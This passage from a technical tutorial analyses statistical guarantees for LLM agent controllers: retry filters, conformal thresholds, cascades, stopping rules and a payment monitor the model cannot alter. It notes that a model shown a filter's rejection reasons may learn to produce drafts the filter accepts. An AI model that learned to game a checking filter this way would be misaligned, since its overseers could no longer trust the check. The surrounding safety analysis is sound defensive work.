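A rule that only stops runs can't add wrong actions, but a retry can. Suppose the company has a second model judge each draft, and this filter passes 5% of wrong drafts. On a task where every draft is wrong, a controller that makes one attempt sends a wrong answer 5% of the time. A controller that retries up to eight times until a draft passes sends one with probability

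1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%,

if the filter's mistakes are independent. The 5% is still correct for each draft. (With a sound proof checker the rate per draft is zero, so retries do no harm.)

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula that also covers tasks the model sometimes gets right. Let p be the chance that a draft is right, τ the share of right drafts that pass and f the share of wrong drafts that pass. Each attempt then passes with probability s = τp + f(1 − p), and the chance of sending a right answer within N attempts is

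(τp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

Replacing τp with f(1 − p) in the first factor gives the chance of sending a wrong answer. Allowing more attempts brings the second factor closer to 1 but does not change the first. If p = 0.1, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a third of the answers that pass are wrong, however many attempts the controller allows.

When tasks vary in difficulty, the share of wrong answers grows with each attempt because the easy tasks finish first. Suppose each draft is right with probability 0.9 on 800 tasks, every draft is wrong on another 200, and the filter is the same.

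| Attempt | Right answers added | Wrong answers added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 648 | 14 |
| 2 | 120 | 10 |
| 3 | 22 | 9 |
| 4 to 8 | 5 | 39 |

The share of sent answers that are wrong rises from 2.1% with one attempt to 8.3% with eight. If the harm from a wrong answer is nine times the benefit of a right one, a second attempt is worth making but a third is not.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports the same pattern on real programming problems. The filter was a benchmark's ordinary unit tests, and a larger hidden set of tests determined whether a program was correct. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For some weak models it was zero when the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the reward for a correct one.

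Real mistakes are not independent, so the actual figure can be lower or higher than 34%. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, passed at least six of eight LLM judges. If the model writes the same wrong draft each time and the filter always gives it the same verdict, the average stays at 5% despite the retries. But if the filter gives reasons for its rejections, the model may learn what the filter accepts, and the figure can exceed 34%.

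A developer can compensate with a stricter filter. To keep the total at 5% over eight attempts without assuming independence, the filter may pass at most 5%/8, or 0.625%, of the wrong drafts at each attempt. To show this with 95% confidence, the filter must reject all of 478 independent wrong drafts, compared with 59 for a rate of 5%. The test drafts must also come from later attempts, because a draft written after seven rejections may be more likely to pass the filter.

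### Thresholds that change the runs

Changing a threshold can also change which situations the agent reaches. Suppose 400 of the agent's 600 answers scored at least 0.95, and 20 of those were wrong. The developer sees this 5% error rate in the logs and raises the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95. The controller now searches again on the other 200 tasks instead of deferring them, which gives the model another chance to report a high score. If 150 of these tasks then reach 0.95 with 45 wrong answers, the agent sends 550 answers and 65 are wrong, or 11.8%. The logs had no data on these extra searches because the old rule ended those runs before they could happen.

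*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) makes the same point about physical controllers. It treats a conformal threshold as valid only for the policy that produced the calibration runs, and adds a correction before using the threshold for the next policy. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) measured how large the effect can be, using recorded movements of a robot arm and a fixed model that predicts what the robot's camera will record next. Prediction sets with a target coverage of 90% covered only 55.0% of outcomes when the mix shifted strongly from small movements to large ones. Giving more weight to the calibration cases that resembled the new mix restored coverage to 90.9%, but reduced the effective sample size from 500 cases to about 73.

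Reweighting requires some data on every action the new policy may take. A controller with fixed thresholds never searches again after a score of 0.92, so its runs provide no data on searching again at that score. The developer could collect this data by having the controller run an extra search on a random tenth of such tasks. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start from a policy known to be safe and use its runs to calculate how much more often a new policy may take each action. The new policy may not take any action that the safe policy never takes.

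### Calibrating on whole runs

The simplest remedy is to fix every rule first, including the retries and the alarm, and then run the complete policy on new labelled tasks. Each task counts once, however many drafts it took. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) proves a bound of this kind for agents that use tools. It sets a risk threshold for accepting finished runs, using the same counting rule as for an average limit on false alarms. With 199 calibration runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold may accept at most nine failed runs. As with KnowNo, only whole runs need to be exchangeable, not the steps within them.

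The proof sets the loss to zero whenever the system intervenes. This is right if intervening means deferring to a person. But the listed interventions include retrieving again, after which the agent may send a wrong answer. The proof covers this case only if the calibration runs include the second retrieval and its result.

In a test based on a public set of reading questions, Opoku and Banahene made retrieval harder after calibration. The target was 8%, but a threshold on the final answer alone accepted failed runs in 31.7% of cases. A threshold on the whole run kept this rate near zero, but the system intervened on 68% of questions. The theorem does not cover this result, because the change in retrieval broke exchangeability.

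Whole-run calibration takes a lot of work to maintain because changing the prompt or the number of retries means running the labelled tasks again. Comparing several versions on the same tasks also requires correcting for multiple tests.

### Dividing an error budget between stages

A developer may also want to know which part of the policy uses up the allowed errors. Wrong-action rates can be used for this because they add up across stages, unlike error rates among accepted answers. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* that wrong-action rates add up because at most one stage accepts each question.

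The method gives each stage a share of the budget and checks each stage on separate data. If every stage passes, the company can use the cascade. The proof covers the whole procedure, even if the stages make related mistakes. For three models, the method used 2,275 labelled questions per benchmark: 255 to build candidate policies, 1,000 to choose one and 1,020 to certify it.

The main results use an error budget of 45%, which is very loose, since the cheapest model alone got only 25.3% of the MMLU test questions wrong. The guarantee also leaves out questions that no stage accepts. The system still gives users its most confident answer to these questions, but errors in those answers do not count towards the budget.

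*Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents MiCP, a method that divides a budget between the turns of a single agent. After each turn, the controller samples 15 answers, groups equivalent ones and stops the agent if they agree strongly enough. Otherwise the agent searches again. MiCP returns a set of answers, which also contains the label "Can't Answer" if the agent uses all its turns.

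The controller can err by stopping before the right answer has appeared. Suppose the overall limit on misses is 10%, and on 30% of questions no turn ever produces the right answer. MiCP then lets the controller stop too early on up to 10% of 30%, or 3%, of all questions. If half the questions still lack the right answer after the first turn and 40% of those still running lack it after the second, the controller could stop 2% of the first group and 5% of the second, because 0.5 × 2% + 0.4 × 5% = 3%. MiCP chooses the split by searching on separate data.

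The stated guarantee is that, with probability at least 90% in this example, the set contains the right answer if any turn would have produced it, and "Can't Answer" if none would. The proof has gaps. Zhou and colleagues fit the stopping thresholds on the same 300 questions they use to calibrate the final set, so the thresholds depend on those questions but not on the new one. The proof therefore can't treat the calibration questions and the new question as exchangeable. The effect is probably small, and using separate questions for the two steps would remove it. The published stopping rule also compares an answer's frequency with a threshold computed from entropies, which are a different quantity.

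The proof and the method also define an answerable question differently. In the method, a question is answerable only if a right answer appears before the agent stops. The proof also includes questions whose right answer would have appeared later. This difference looks fixable, since the 3% in the example already covers every run that stops too soon.

The evidence that MiCP reaches its target is therefore mainly empirical. Across five question datasets and three models, coverage was at or above the target in nearly all cases. Early stopping cut Qwen3.5-9B's average from three turns to 1.78 on one dataset but saved GPT-4o mini no turns on another. The average answer set contained between two and 43 answers, depending on the model and dataset, and a customer can't use 43 answers. As with other conformal sets, coverage also doesn't limit the error rate of an agent that acts only on single answers.

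### Tuning the policy and threshold together

*Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the policy and the threshold together during training. A small Llama model answers a question, and GPT-4o checks the answer and may offer another. A small neural network then gives a probability to each of three actions: return the Llama answer, return the GPT-4o answer, or try another round, for at most four rounds in total. The system follows every action whose probability is at least the threshold κ, so it can return up to eight answers.

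Training alternates between making the network cheaper and correcting κ. If misses are limited to 10%, each miss should lower κ by nine units and each success should raise it by one, so that κ settles where one question in ten is a miss. The published formula has the opposite sign, which would remove answers after a miss. Coverage converges to the target if the network stabilizes, which Si and colleagues assume.

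They avoid that assumption by finally freezing the network and choosing κ on 200 new questions by ordinary conformal calibration. This works because κ determines only which answers to return and when to stop, not what the models write in a given round. If the developer records all four rounds, the developer can use the same runs to test every value of κ. In the customer-service example, by contrast, the logs ended where the old threshold had stopped the run.

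The table compares their method with one that trains the network first and calibrates κ only afterwards. Costs are for 200 test questions.

| Questions and small model | Cost, tuned together | Coverage | Answers per set | Cost, calibrated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama 2 7B | 6.6 cents | 90.2% | 2.35 | 7.8 cents |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 7.1 cents | 90.1% | 3.18 | 8.0 cents |
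| MMLU, Llama 2 7B | 7.9 cents | 92.0% | 2.14 | 22.3 cents |
| MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.8 cents | 90.1% | 2.66 | 12.1 cents |

These savings range from 11% to 64%, though Si and colleagues describe them as 12% to 27%. The theorem concerns only coverage, so the savings are measured rather than proved. Coverage here also counts a question as a success when none of the eight possible answers was right. By this generous count, a version that returned a single answer had 83.2% coverage on HotpotQA with Llama 2.

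### A certified controller with a model above it

Engineers who let language models supervise machines face a related problem, and they often solve it by limiting what the model can change. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys such systems. In the usual design, a conventional controller reacts within milliseconds, and the model adjusts the controller's settings, such as a target speed, every few seconds or minutes.

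If the controller is proved stable under bounded disturbances, it can tolerate bounded mistakes in its settings. Suppose a machine's deviation from its target halves at each step and a bad setting adds at most one unit. The deviation then settles at no more than two units, because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. Code can enforce the one-unit limit by rejecting settings outside a fixed range, so the result holds even if the model always chooses the worst permitted setting. Du and Chan's version, which they call "a design template, not a theorem", is weaker because it assumes a probability bound on the model's error. They acknowledge that nobody can yet supply such a bound in general.

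Switching between controllers needs its own stability proof, even if each controller is stable alone. For example, a system might have two numbers, x and y, that should both go to zero. Mode A replaces x with 2y and sets y to zero. Mode B replaces y with 2x and sets x to zero. Either mode alone brings both numbers to zero within two steps. But if a model alternates between them, starting with mode A at x = 0 and y = 1, the nonzero number becomes 2, 4, 8 and so on. Requiring at least two steps in each mode would prevent this growth. Du and Chan found that researchers have done little analysis of stability when a language model triggers the switches.

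### The full guarantee for the customer-service agent

Suppose the developer combines the rules in one policy. The agent makes at most eight model calls. It sends an answer only if the answer scores at least 0.9 during the run and at least 0.97 at the final check. An alarm can end the run early and defer the task. The developer sets the alarm using at least 59 successful runs, recorded with all the other rules in place but the alarm off. The developer then freezes the whole policy and runs it on 1,000 new labelled tasks. The agent sends 300 answers, of which 20 are wrong.

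The company can then state the following:

1. Every run ends after at most eight model calls. This assumes that every call and search either returns or reaches a deadline, and that no other code resets the counter or restarts the run.
2. For each order and amount, the agent never makes more payments than a person has approved. This assumes that all payments go through the monitor, that it checks and removes an approval in one step, and that the model can neither create approvals nor alter the monitor.
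3. The agent never sends an answer that scores below 0.97. This assumes that the final check is the only route to the customer and that the code rejects scores that are not numbers.
4. With 95% confidence, at most 9.6% of the answers sent are wrong, and so are at most 5% of the answers counted over all tasks. This assumes that the 1,000 tasks and future tasks are independent draws from the same distribution, that the labels are correct, that nobody used these tasks to choose a setting, and that the model, prompts, tools and rules stay the same.
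5. With 95% confidence, the alarm stops at most 5% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. This assumes that the held-out successes and future ones are independent draws from the same distribution, that their labels are correct, that the developer used none of them to design the alarm, and that the other rules stay the same.

Statements 4 and 5 both hold with at least 90% confidence, because each has at most a 5% chance of being false. They are about averages, so the error rate on refund-law questions could be much higher than 9.6%.

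If the developer later raises the limit from eight calls to ten, the first statement needs only a new number, and the second and third stay the same. The last two do not apply again until the developer has recalibrated the alarm and run the new policy on fresh labelled tasks.
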